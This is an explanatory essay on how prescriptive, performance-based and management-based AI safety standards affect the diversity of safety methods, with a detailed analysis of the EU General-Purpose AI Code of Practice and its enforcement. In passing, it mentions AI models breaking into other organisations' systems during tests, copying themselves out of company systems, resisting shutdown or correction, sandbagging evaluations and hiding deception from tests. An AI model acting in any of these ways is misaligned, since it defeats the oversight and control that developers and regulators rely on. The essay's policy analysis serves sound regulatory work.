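# Performance-based and prescriptive AI safety standards, and their effect on the diversity of safety methods

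## Kinds of safety standard and how they can narrow the choice of methods

A safety standard sets the conditions that a product or its maker must meet before others treat the product as safe. Governments write some standards into law. Private bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publish others, which firms adopt by choice or because a customer or regulator asks for them. Boilers, aircraft, drugs and buildings have had safety standards for generations. Since about 2023, legislators, standards bodies and AI companies have also been writing them for advanced AI, mainly for the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT.

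A safety standard can specify the result and let firms choose how to achieve it, or it can specify the technique, the design or the test. Choosing between these is difficult for AI because engineers do not yet agree on how to make very capable models safe. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) assume that the risks of the most capable systems are poorly understood and that many safety practices are still nascent. A standard based on today's practices might improve safety at the weakest developers but reduce methodological diversity, meaning the use of different methods, with different weaknesses, for making AI systems safe and for checking that they are. Less diversity raises the risk of lock-in, in which a method persists because rules, evidence and skills have developed around it, even when a better one exists. It also raises the risk of correlated failure,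 in which several systems fail together because they share a weakness.

### One requirement written three ways

A government that wants to stop AI models from giving people usable help with making a biological weapon could write the requirement as a prescriptive, performance-based or management-based standard.

A prescriptive standard names the technique, design or procedure that firms must use. Schuett and colleagues give this example of a specific rule: "models must be fine-tuned using reinforcement learning from human feedback". In this technique, people compare alternative answers from a model, and the developer trains a second model to predict which answers people prefer. The developer then adjusts the original model so that its answers score higher on those predictions. An inspector can check compliance from the training records, but a developer could comply and still have a model that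 helps with the weapon.

A performance-based standard specifies the required result and lets the firm choose the method. For example, the government might require that trained testers obtain usable help in fewer than one in 10,000 attempts (an invented figure). A developer could meet that limit by training with human feedback, removing dangerous material from the training data, screening users' requests with a separate filter, or using a method nobody has tried yet. The difficulty is then in measuring the result. To show with 95% confidence that the success rate is below one in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 independent attempts with no successes, and those attempts have to resemble what real attackers would do.

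A management-based standard requires a firm to plan, document and review how it controls risk, without prescribing a method or a measured result. The developer would have to list the ways its model could help a weapon-maker, write down a control for each, test the controls, keep records and revise the plan when something goes wrong. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, favour this design for AI. They would have firms document each system's uses and goals, identify its possible failures and harms, and repeatedly plan, act, check and correct. Regulators could inspect the documents, and outside auditors could review the firm's procedures.

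### When each kind suits the problem

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort rules by which stage of a firm's work they regulate. Management-based rules apply at the planning stage. Technology-based rules, their name for prescriptive ones, apply at the acting stage, when the firm chooses equipment and carries out procedures. Performance-based rules apply to the output, which includes both the product and the social harm or benefit.

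Performance-based rules are practical if a regulator can cheaply measure the harm or something that tracks it closely. If the regulated firms are similar and their technology is stable, the regulator can find one good technique and require all of them to use it. Coglianese and Lazer see the strongest case for management-based rules where neither condition holds, since the firms know far more than the regulator about their own risks.

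Food safety is one of their examples. American meat inspectors used to look at and smell carcasses, which does not reveal bacteria. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began to require that each meat and poultry plant analyse its own process, find the points at which it could control contamination, set a limit for each point and monitor it. The plant chooses the limits and the equipment. It does not need approval in advance, but inspectors can read its records and take samples. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals is less demanding. Firms must analyse their use of the chemicals and plan to reduce it, but they need not carry out the plan. Management-based rules can thus leave both the method and the result up to the firm. Coglianese and Lazer warn that firms will probably neglect costly plans unless the regulator can make them take the public goal seriously. The later record is fairly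 encouraging, though. Coglianese and Crum cite studies that found less toxic air pollution in states with planning laws, and less foodborne illness after the food rules took effect.

Coglianese and Crum place AI among the cases where neither condition holds. AI systems differ in design and use, they change quickly, and the outputs of concern are often too many or too ill-defined for an outsider to monitor. Coglianese and Crum make an exception for narrow uses, such as a car's braking system, which can face the ordinary braking test whether or not it contains AI. The argument is weaker for the developers of the largest models than for AI as a whole. There are few of them, and they train their models in broadly similar ways, so a regulator could describe a common technique at any one moment. But their techniques change over time, so a rule written around the common one would become outdated.

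*Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2004) summarises a 2002 workshop in Washington, where officials and researchers agreed that performance-based rules depend on a regulator's ability to specify, measure and monitor performance. An instrument in a smokestack can record emissions continuously, but regulators and firms have to use models to predict the risk of a reactor meltdown because they cannot measure it directly. These models cannot cover every sequence of events, and they include judgements about such things as how people react to a fire alarm. One participant worried about "legitimate self-delusion", in which a firm interprets its own model in the way that suits it.

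Some participants thought performance-based rules were preferable in most situations. Some of them, along with other participants, conceded that there was hardly any evidence for this. Coglianese and colleagues searched for a systematic study comparing the two approaches and found none. They also record an argument for prescriptive rules, which is that requiring a particular design may be better when the stakes are high and existing technology is known to work well. The worst AI accidents are like meltdowns in that developers must predict them, and the stakes are also high. But people disagree about whether any current technique for controlling AI models is known to work well.

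### Means and ends, micro and macro

Because the labels "prescriptive" and "performance-based" cause problems, *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), a US National Academies study of the rules for pipelines and offshore oil, replaces them with a grid in its second chapter, *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*. One axis separates rules about means (actions a firm must take) from rules about ends (results it must reach or avoid). The other separates micro rules, aimed at one contributor to a problem, from macro rules, aimed at the whole problem. The table gives one of the chapter's examples for each cell, with an invented AI counterpart.

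| Type of rule | Usual label | Industrial example | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro-means | Prescriptive | Install a particular type of valve | Train with human feedback |
| Micro-ends | Performance-based | Keep sulphur dioxide emissions below a set level | Keep dangerous answers below a set rate on a test |
| Macro-means | Management-based | Establish and carry out a safety management programme | Write, follow and revise a plan for controlling the model's risks |
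| Macro-ends | General duty or liability | Keep the workplace free from recognised hazards | Pay for any catastrophe the model causes |

The grid adapts an earlier one by Coglianese, so it refines the typology above and gives it little independent support. It does show two things that the three-way division does not show. Rules about ends differ in how much freedom they leave, and more methods can meet a target that is closer to the final harm. Coglianese and colleagues contrast a duty to prevent injuries in air crashes, which leaves a manufacturer wide discretion, with a required level of engine power, which leaves much less.

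The grid also shows that management-based rules are prescriptive about management. The National Academies observe that these rules prescribe no particular technology, but tell a firm how to manage itself and allow no substitute for the required planning. Some professionals nevertheless call them "performance-based", so a reader who sees that label on an AI standard has to check whether the developer must reach a result or only follow a process.

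Regulators usually combine the types. American pipeline rules, an example used by the National Academies, require operators to protect steel pipe from corrosion with a low-voltage current, because the cause is well understood and the same remedy works almost everywhere. To prevent bursting, the rules give a formula for the maximum safe pressure, and the designer may adjust the steel, wall thickness or manufacturing method to stay within it. Damage from excavation varies by neighbourhood, so each operator must write its own prevention programme and join a notification system for people who plan to dig.

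The British regulator requires a safety case for offshore platforms, where many factors interact. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The operator makes the argument and the regulator judges it. The National Academies class safety-case rules as macro-means and point out that they apply in addition to many detailed technical requirements.

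### Four routes to lock-in

Any of these kinds of standard can end up holding firms to one method, most plainly when the rule names it. Coglianese and Lazer note that a required technology can remove a firm's incentive to look for a cheaper or better one. They add that in pollution control, firms that have invested in required equipment may rely on it and neglect manufacturing changes that would use fewer polluting chemicals. A human-feedback rule would affect AI developers in the same way. A company that discovered a better technique would still have to pay for the old one, so its managers would have less reason to fund the search for one. This is partly why Schuett and colleagues, who would have regulators begin mostly with broad principles, expect detailed rules to become outdated quickly.

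Legislators can soften a prescriptive rule with an equivalence clause, which lets a firm use a different method if it shows that the method is at least as safe. Showing this can be hard. A regulator may be willing in principle to accept several methods as ways of meeting a requirement, known as means of compliance, while only one has a published checklist and auditors who know it. The law can add to that method's advantage with a presumption of conformity, under which a firm that follows a recognised standard counts as meeting the law unless someone shows otherwise, while a firm that uses another method has to make its whole case itself.

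Suppose that documenting the usual method costs a developer $1 million, while proving a new one costs $5 million and has a 70% chance of being accepted by the regulator. If the regulator refuses, the developer must document the usual method as well. On average the new method costs $4.3 million more, and the developer can use it only 70% of the time, so it must be worth more than about $6 million to the developer to justify the attempt. This calculation leaves out any extra safety that benefits only the public, and once the regulator has accepted the method, rivals can use the precedent without paying for it. The cost is hardest on small firms. Participants in the 2002 workshop said that some firms would rather have instructions than pay to work out how to meet a goal, and that voluntary codes of practice written to help them can become prescriptive in effect.

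Requiring every firm to pass the same test narrows the choice of safety methods, even when the rule doesn't prescribe a method. One of Schuett and colleagues' examples of a specific rule would require developers to evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities using a set protocol. Developers would then have good reason to pursue whatever improves their scores, but they would get no credit for reducing dangers outside the test or for finding new ways of testing. Coglianese and colleagues describe the same problem in nuclear safety, where a general goal can come with such detailed instructions for modelling accidents that many of the drawbacks of prescription return. Also, if a common test misses a flaw, every developer with that flaw passes.

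One way to avoid this is to have several examiners. Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, proposed that governments set the outcomes and oversee private regulators, which would compete to sell their services to AI firms. Each private regulator could develop its own checking methods. However, an examiner that depends on the firms for income has a motive to be lenient. Clark and Hadfield discuss the risks of capture and collusion, and cite the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as warnings about mixed public and private oversight.

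A vague duty can also lock in a technique, even if no legislator chose it. A standard may require "best practice" and leave auditors to interpret the term, which they will often do by looking at what most firms do. If three of five developers use one technique, the other two can reduce their legal risk by adopting it, which gives auditors even more reason to expect it. The first developer to use a new method then has to explain why it departed from common practice. Management-based standards are particularly prone to this, because an auditor who reads a plan needs something to compare it with.

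These habits are hard to undo. Officials at the 2002 workshop who had tried to move their agencies from prescriptive to performance-based rules said progress was slow because regulators were comfortable with the existing approach, measurement was difficult, and legislation had been written around required designs. One compared the work to redesigning a skyscraper after it was built. Several thought a full change might take a generation.

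Narrowing the choice of methods is sometimes right. Few people would want each pipeline company to test its own theory of corrosion. A required method is easy to inspect, and it protects the public from firms that would use their freedom to do less. But requiring a method is harder to justify when there is less confidence that it works.

### What diversity is worth

A hypothetical example shows how a loss of diversity could change the risk of failure. Five AI developers each have a 2% chance, over some period, that their safety methods fail badly. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%, and the chance that all five fail is 0.02⁵, or about 3 in a billion. If all five instead use the same method, and the whole 2% comes from a single flaw in it, either all of them fail or none do. The chance of at least one failure then falls to 2%, but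 the chance that all five fail rises to 2%.

| Source of each developer's 2% risk | At least one fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely separate flaws | 9.6% | about 3 in a billion |
| One tenth from a shared flaw | 8.9% | 0.2% |
| Entirely one shared flaw | 2% | 2% |

The middle row is closest to practice. Separately built systems are not always fully independent, and even if only a tenth of each developer's risk comes from a shared source, the chance that all fail together rises more than 600,000-fold.

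Whether the last column matters depends on the kind of failure. Diversity helps when a working system can replace a failed one or contain it. For example, if hospitals rely on several AI models and one begins to give dangerous advice, they can switch to another that still works. A company might also use one developer's model to monitor another's and stop it when it misbehaves, which works only if the monitoring model does not have the same fault.

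Diversity of methods does not by itself help where a single failure is enough. If one model gives one group what it needs to start a pandemic, four sound models elsewhere do not prevent it. The relevant figure is then the chance of at least one failure, which is higher with five separate flaws (9.6%) than with one shared flaw (2%). The expected number of failures is 0.1 in every row, and sharing a flaw only makes them happen together. To reduce this kind of harm, developers have to lower each model's 2% chance of failure. Different methods can still contribute if each developer layers them. Two safeguards that each miss 10% of dangerous requests let through 1% if their misses are independent, and 10% if they miss the same requests.

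The calculation also assumes a fixed 2% failure rate, which favours diversity when the worry is that all five systems will fail. A regulator might know of a method that fails 1% of the time when the alternatives fail 3% of the time. Requiring the better method would cut the chance of at least one failure from about 14% to 1%, but leave a 1% chance that all five fail at once. A government should require it if it fears any single accident, but not if it fears losing every system together.

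Variety also helps people learn which methods work. If all developers use one method and it fails, they learn that it is faulty but not what would have worked better. Coglianese and Lazer count the freedom to experiment among the advantages of management-based rules. Variety helps people learn even about harms that a single failure can cause, provided that faults show up first in small incidents or in tests. But learning from rare failures is slow. Telling a method that fails 1% of the time from one that fails 3% of the time takes roughly 770 trials of each, at the statistical error rates that researchers usually accept. Serious accidents at five developers cannot provide that much data, so the evidence has to come from tests, near misses and minor incidents. Coglianese and Crum suggest a compulsory central system for reporting AI incidents, partly modelled on the anonymous reports about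 pilots that the US aviation regulator collects. People using such reports to compare methods would need a common measure of failure, but a regulator that supplies one also gives every developer the same target.

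## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mostly concerns AI systems with particular uses, such as recruitment or medical devices. One chapter deals with general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products. The developers of the most capable models can meet their legal duties by following the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Code's Safety and Security chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects these developers to test and secure their models, and thought the chapter might influence expectations outside Europe.

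Developers who follow the chapter have wide freedom in how they make a model safe, but less in how they measure its dangers. The chapter is therefore more likely to keep them using today's tests than today's alignment methods, the techniques for getting a model to behave as its developer intends.

### Three ways to comply

Article 53 of the Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to prepare technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 adds four duties for models "with systemic risk", roughly those at the frontier of capability that could cause large-scale harm. Their developers must evaluate the models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware against attack. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took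 more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

None of these duties specifies a training technique. But the duty to evaluate refers to "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", so the Act's preference for common tests predates the Code.

A developer can show that it meets Article 55 by following an approved code of practice or, once one exists, a European harmonised standard. A developer that does neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. The Act reserves the presumption of conformity for harmonised standards, so a signatory relies on the Code as evidence, which the Commission can still find insufficient. The French law firm UGGC Avocats, however, wrote in *AI Act* (2025) that signing the Code should bring a presumption of compliance.

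Signing is nevertheless the easier course. According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories will have less administrative work and more legal certainty than developers who prove compliance in other ways. In *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, says these other ways may be more burdensome and time-consuming. UGGC Avocats add that the Commission had announced stricter controls for developers who do not sign. A developer with an unusual approach to safety could therefore face extra burdens if it had to work outside the Code, so it matters how much room the Code gives such an approach.

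Most of the leading Western developers have signed the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, objected that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. His objection was to the extent of the obligations and does not show that Meta wanted to use a different safety method. But if Meta places a model with systemic risk on the European market, the Commission will have to decide what counts as an adequate alternative to the Code.

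### Freedom to choose safeguards

The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments, divided into more specific "measures". One of the vice-chairs, Markus Anderljung, also co-wrote *From Principles to Rules*, which recommended that regulators begin mostly with broad principles.

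The chapter is mainly a management-based standard. Each signatory writes a safety and security framework describing how it will assess and control its models' risks. Before releasing a model, the signatory identifies the systemic risks, considers how each could arise, tests the model, estimates the probability and severity of harm, and decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It then sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Every signatory must consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

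Within this common process, the measures differ in how much they leave to the developer.

| Clause | What the chapter fixes | What the developer chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Safety mitigations (Measure 5.1) | They must be appropriate and withstand attack | The technique |
| Security (Measure 6.2, Appendix 4) | 25 objectives, each with a listed safeguard | The listed safeguard, or another that meets the objective |
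| Responsibility for risk (Measure 8.1) | Four responsibilities that the company must assign | A listed arrangement that counts as sufficient, or another |
| Deciding whether risk is acceptable (Measure 4.1) | Risk tiers based on capability for the four named risks | The level of each tier and its consequences |
| Evaluations (Measure 3.2, Appendix 3) | Tests at least at the state of the art, usually with outside evaluators | Which tests |

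Measure 5.1 is the most open. The text, available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, gives only examples of acceptable safeguards. A developer might filter the training data, screen the model's inputs and outputs, train it to refuse certain requests, or limit access to approved users. The examples also include techniques for making groups of AI agents safe, "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees", and "other emerging safety mitigations". A quantitative guarantee would be something like a mathematical proof that a model's chance of taking a forbidden action stays below a stated limit. Researchers are still working out how to provide one for large general-purpose models, so the drafters have left room for a method that developers cannot yet use.

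The measure does require that safeguards be robust "under adversarial pressure", for instance when someone retrains the model to remove its refusals or writes a prompt designed to get around them. This requirement suits safeguards against misuse better than it suits some work on loss of control. For example, a developer might train a model not to resist being switched off, and the effect might last through ordinary use but disappear after hostile retraining. The developer would then have to argue that this is acceptable given the model's "release and distribution strategy", which the measure refers to, perhaps because outsiders have no access to the model's parameters. The measure seems to allow that argument, but someone at the AI Office would have to agree with it.

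The glossary also supports new methods. It defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether the developer uses best practices, the state of the art, or more innovative methods that go beyond it. Measure 10.1 requires developers to keep a justification for whichever method they choose. A company that trains with human feedback must therefore keep the same kind of justification as one that has invented a new method, although the company using human feedback can cite more precedents.

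Recital (f), in the preamble, comes closest to an equivalence clause for safety methods. Signatories agree that if a developer demonstrates "equal or superior safety or security outcomes through alternative means" more efficiently, others should recognise this as an advance in the state of the art. As protection for new methods, the recital has weaknesses. It guides how the measures are read but creates no procedure for approving a developer's method. Its wording also leaves out a method that is safer but less efficient, although the recital's general encouragement of innovation would still apply. A new method that qualified would merit "consideration for wider adoption", so it could become the next common practice.

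The Code's Safety and Security chapter ranks methods at three levels. Best practice is what developers of models with systemic risk accept as the best way to assess and reduce that risk. The state of the art is the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice. More innovative methods rank above both. The ranking has no place for a method that is about as good as the usual one but fails in different circumstances, so a developer gets no credit under the Code for adding diversity.

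The definition of best practice also gives a small group of companies great influence. The chairs drafted the chapter on the assumption that only 5 to 15 developers would be subject to it. If most of them train and test their models in similar ways, best practice will describe what they do. The drafters limited this effect by often requiring "at least" the state of the art, so a developer cannot always defend a method by showing that its rivals use it. A developer that keeps the same methods while the field advances could also fall out of compliance. However, the chapter does not say how to identify the state of the art.

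### Security rules with a substitute

The Code is much more specific about security. Appendix 4 gives 25 objectives for protecting a model, each with one or more safeguards. For example, to prevent unauthorised access to stored model parameters, the developer should encrypt them with at least 256-bit security and keep the keys on a special chip. To reduce the risk that a model copies itself out of the company's systems, the developer should run it inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment.

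Measure 6.2 allows a developer to replace any of these safeguards with an alternative that achieves the same objective. The developer must explain the substitution in its report to the AI Office under Measure 7.3, but it does not need permission beforehand and does not have to prove that the alternative is at least as good as the listed safeguard. This makes the clause easier to use than many equivalence clauses.

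The developer must also set a security goal that states which attackers it intends to keep out. These must include hostile groups outside government. The glossary describes such groups as comparable to about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation, with attack infrastructure already in place but no access to the target. This is close to a performance-based standard, since a company could hire a team of that size to try to break in.

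Encryption, access controls and background checks have long records outside AI, so the drafters could recommend particular safeguards with some confidence. Alignment methods had no comparable record. This difference fits the 2002 workshop's argument for requiring proven designs. The substitute clause could also serve as a model for later versions of Measure 5.1. If the AI Office gets enough evidence to recommend a particular alignment method, it could pair the recommendation with an objective and allow alternatives.

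### Fixed ways of measuring danger

Measure 4.1 requires developers to define tiers for each of the four named risks. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. Developers may add other criteria, such as the model's propensities (what it tends to do). They may replace tiers altogether only for risks outside the four.

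The requirement affects safety methods unequally. If one developer removes virology papers from its training data and the resulting model cannot help design a pathogen, the model may fall into a lower tier. If another developer leaves the knowledge in place but successfully trains its model never to give such help, the model's capabilities are unchanged, so it stays in the higher tier on a scale based only on capability. The second developer can still argue that the overall risk is acceptable, because the final decision accounts for safeguards. But it must prove that the safeguard works, allow a safety margin for the chance that someone defeats it, and test it under attack. The first developer must also test whether the removal worked, but it can use ordinary capability evaluations.

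There are good reasons for this difference. Someone who steals a model can often train away its refusals, while restoring missing knowledge takes more work. Developers also find it easier to measure what a model can do than what it would do in a situation they have never tested. But propensities are central to loss of control. Two equally capable models might differ greatly in how likely they are to resist correction, and a tier system based on capability alone would put them in the same tier.

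The measure lets each developer decide where to set the tiers and how much risk is acceptable, and requires it to justify those decisions. The developer may express its estimates of harm as numbers or as words such as "moderate" or "critical". Two companies could therefore test identical models, get identical results and make opposite decisions about release, each following its own framework. The strongest argument for calling the Code too loose is that it sets no final result that an outsider can check. The chapter binds a developer to a demanding procedure, but any limit on the final risk depends on whether the AI Office challenges the developer's justification.

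Evaluations must meet a higher formal standard than safeguards. Under Measure 3.2 and Appendix 3, evaluations and the developer's methods for modelling and estimating risk must be at least state of the art. The developer can choose among question sets, practical tasks, attacks by human testers, experiments on how much a model helps people, simulations and other methods. It must also do some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. The chapter does not name a benchmark or a pass mark, so developers have no single score to train towards.

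Appendix 3 requires test results to be accurate in the test setting, meaningful outside it and reproducible by others. Testers must draw out the model's full abilities, using at least as much skill as the relevant attackers would have, and guard against a model that deliberately underperforms. The chapter's definitions give examples of the expected evidence, such as large enough samples, repeated tests under different conditions and close inspection of the model's outputs.

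Some details of the Code are based on how models are built today. Testers should have access, where appropriate, to the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards, such as one trained to be helpful without refusing anything. A method that builds safety into a model from the start might produce no such version. The Code allows for this with the words "if it exists", but the developer would then need another way to separate the effect of its safeguards from the model's underlying abilities. The report to the AI Office must similarly include the system prompt, which is text that instructs the model before each conversation, and the topics on which the model should refuse instructions. Neither requirement prevents a developer from controlling its model differently, but a report on an unfamiliar design would be harder to fit under the expected headings.

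The rules on outside evaluators also push developers towards familiar tests. A developer must normally have its model tested by independent experts as well as its own staff. The chapter suggests that people who carry out evaluations should have a doctorate or equivalent experience, three years of relevant work, or a published evaluation method of their own that is peer-reviewed or widely used. In new fields, experience in a related field can count. Even so, the people with the clearest qualifications will often be those who developed or worked with the existing tests. They may be good at spotting weaknesses in a new test, but a developer who wants an evaluation based on different assumptions may struggle to find anyone qualified to run it. A developer that can't find qualified outside evaluators may proceed without them, but it must count their absence as an additional source of uncertainty.

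### The exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models

Appendix 2 lets developers skip some of this work when a new model is no more dangerous than an earlier one. The earlier model must qualify as a "safe reference model". It must either have gone on sale before the chapter was published, or have since passed the full assessment, with its report received by the AI Office. The developer must also know enough about the reference model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards, which the Code assumes when the model is the developer's own, and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

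The new model then has to meet three conditions for the risk in question:

- The developer does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the harm could occur.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on short tests of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
- No known difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and the developer has no other reason to expect one.

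If the model qualifies, the developer does not have to use independent evaluators before release or give outside researchers the usual free access afterwards. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the developer also does not have to update its report every six months or publish a summary of it.

Suppose a developer trained model A with human feedback, and A has passed the full assessment. The developer then trains model B with a new alignment method. B scores the same as A on every test of ability, and early experiments suggest it is less likely to deceive its users. At the same time, the developer trains model C, a slightly smaller version of A, using the old method.

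C should qualify easily. The developer can argue that C will fail in the same ways as A, and everything it has learned about A is relevant. B meets the condition on test scores just as well, and its new training method does not disqualify it. But the developer must consider whether that method could produce a new kind of failure. For example, it might teach B to hide deception from the tests that showed an improvement. Years of experience with A cannot rule this out. Appendix 2 also requires a sufficiently wide safety margin for uncertainty, and the uncertainty about B is greater. A cautious developer would probably put B through the full assessment and claim the exemption for C.

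The exemption thus appears to favor models that resemble earlier ones. This is an inference from the text, since no published decision shows how the AI Office has applied the exemption to a new alignment method. The exemption is based on a comparison of risks and does not require the same training technique, but resemblance provides evidence that makes the exemption easier to claim.

The condition on test scores can also exclude a model that is safer overall. If model D uses the new alignment method, and is much less likely to misbehave than A but more capable by enough to matter for the risk, it cannot qualify even if its overall risk is lower. A developer therefore cannot use better alignment to offset greater capability when seeking the exemption, although the name "similarly safe or safer" suggests a comparison of overall safety.

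This effect has limits. The most advanced models usually exceed their predecessors' scores, so their developers need the full assessment whatever method they use. The exemption matters more for smaller or cheaper models, but a company would also sensibly try a new method on those first. Once model B has passed the full assessment, it can serve as the reference for later models trained in the same way, so the developer bears much of the extra cost only once. Independent testing is also most useful for unfamiliar methods, and exempting them as readily as familiar ones would make innovation cheaper by removing a check on its results.

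The use of reference models could also help a flaw spread. If several products rely on the same reference model and it has a hidden weakness, the abbreviated checks may miss that weakness in all of them. If the weakness is later discovered and the model loses its status as a safe reference, the Code gives the developer six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment that it skipped.

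### From indicators to judgement

Drafting began in October 2024, and three drafts were published. The second attached key performance indicators to its measures, which would have given developers and inspectors more specific things to check. The third, in March 2025, had none. In the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the drafters said they had strengthened the reporting commitments instead, and told readers not to expect indicators in the final version. They also reduced the number of commitments for models with systemic risk, from 16 in the third draft to ten in the final version.

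Dropping the indicators gave developers more freedom and made the Code's text less likely to lock in particular methods, because an indicator often assumes the method it measures. For example, an indicator for the share of harmful requests that a model refuses would suit a company that trains refusals, but an inspector would learn little from it about a company that removes dangerous knowledge. But without indicators, developers know less in advance about what will satisfy the AI Office. A company that wants certainty may then copy a rival whose report has already gone through without objection, which makes lock-in through common practice somewhat more likely.

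There is also pressure to make the tests more uniform. In *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, Christoph (2026) argues that Europe will have the most influence if its requirements for evaluations, documents and incident reports become standardised and cheap enough for companies to use worldwide. Regulators could then interpret results from evaluators in other countries. Developers would not have to prepare separate evidence for each government, which would help small companies most. However, any blind spot in the common evaluations would affect every country that relied on them. Regulators could reduce that danger by agreeing on how developers describe their tests and results without prescribing the tests themselves.

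The Code is likely to become outdated, so its review matters as much as its first text. In a statement reproduced with the chapter by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs and vice-chairs called for regular reviews, perhaps every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases and continuing guidance in between. The European Commission now promises in its *General FAQ* to review the Code at least every two years. The AI Office will invite signatories to sign each updated version, and they may withdraw from the Code at any time. An update that required a costly new method could therefore lose signatories, so the AI Office has a reason to prefer changes that most of them already accept.

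### Enforcement and interpretation since 2025

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the AI Office can now request documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and issue fines. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

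The first formal requests for information went out within a month, but sources disagree about the date. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, had said the Commission used its powers for the first time that week. The later date may come from a post about the requests that she published the following weekend, which Boursorama mentions in *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026).

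The requests followed a summer in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. Another set of requests, about copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies. In October she named OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026).

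The safety topics that Virkkunen described are mostly about security, evaluation and monitoring, areas where the Code is more specific. None concerns the choice of alignment method. This is weak evidence about how the AI Office would treat an unusual method, because the requests are an early step and their full text is not public. It suggests that a developer will first have to answer questions about the surrounding controls, however it trains the model.

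Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in Europe, thinks the requests show that the AI Office expects companies to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". If he is right, the Code also influences developers who refuse to sign. They would have less freedom than the phrase "alternative adequate means" suggests, because the AI Office would compare the means they chose with the Code's contents. A developer could contest that reading, because the Act refers to compliance with its own duties.

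Signatories also benefit from the Signatory Taskforce, a group chaired by the AI Office that aims to have the Code applied consistently. At its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office explained how data on the use of a released model can help assess its risks. It also discussed the "marginal-risk" clauses in some developers' frameworks, which let a developer go ahead with a more capable model in response to a competitor's release of a potentially unsafe one. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* records the AI Office's position that developers should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with suitable safeguards.

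The discussion shows how the AI Office can narrow an open clause without changing the Code. Measure 4.1 lets each developer define acceptable risk, but developers now know that one way of defining it will meet resistance. *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, in Digital Magazin, argues that such meetings reveal, long before the first fines, which interpretations will prevail. In this case the AI Office restricted an excuse for accepting more risk, which does little to limit the choice of safety methods. It could use the same forum, which includes the largest developers but not those outside the Code, to settle what counts as a state-of-the-art evaluation.

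The AI Office has also begun to publish more detailed interpretations. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) analyses Commitment 8, which concerns who within a company is responsible for risk. It draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and ends with priorities and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1. That measure already describes one arrangement that counts as sufficient, including a board committee to oversee risk and a senior manager who monitors it without running research or products. A checklist makes this arrangement even easier to adopt and inspect. This probably does little harm for company organisation, since other industries have used similar arrangements for years, but a checklist for alignment methods would carry a greater risk of lock-in.

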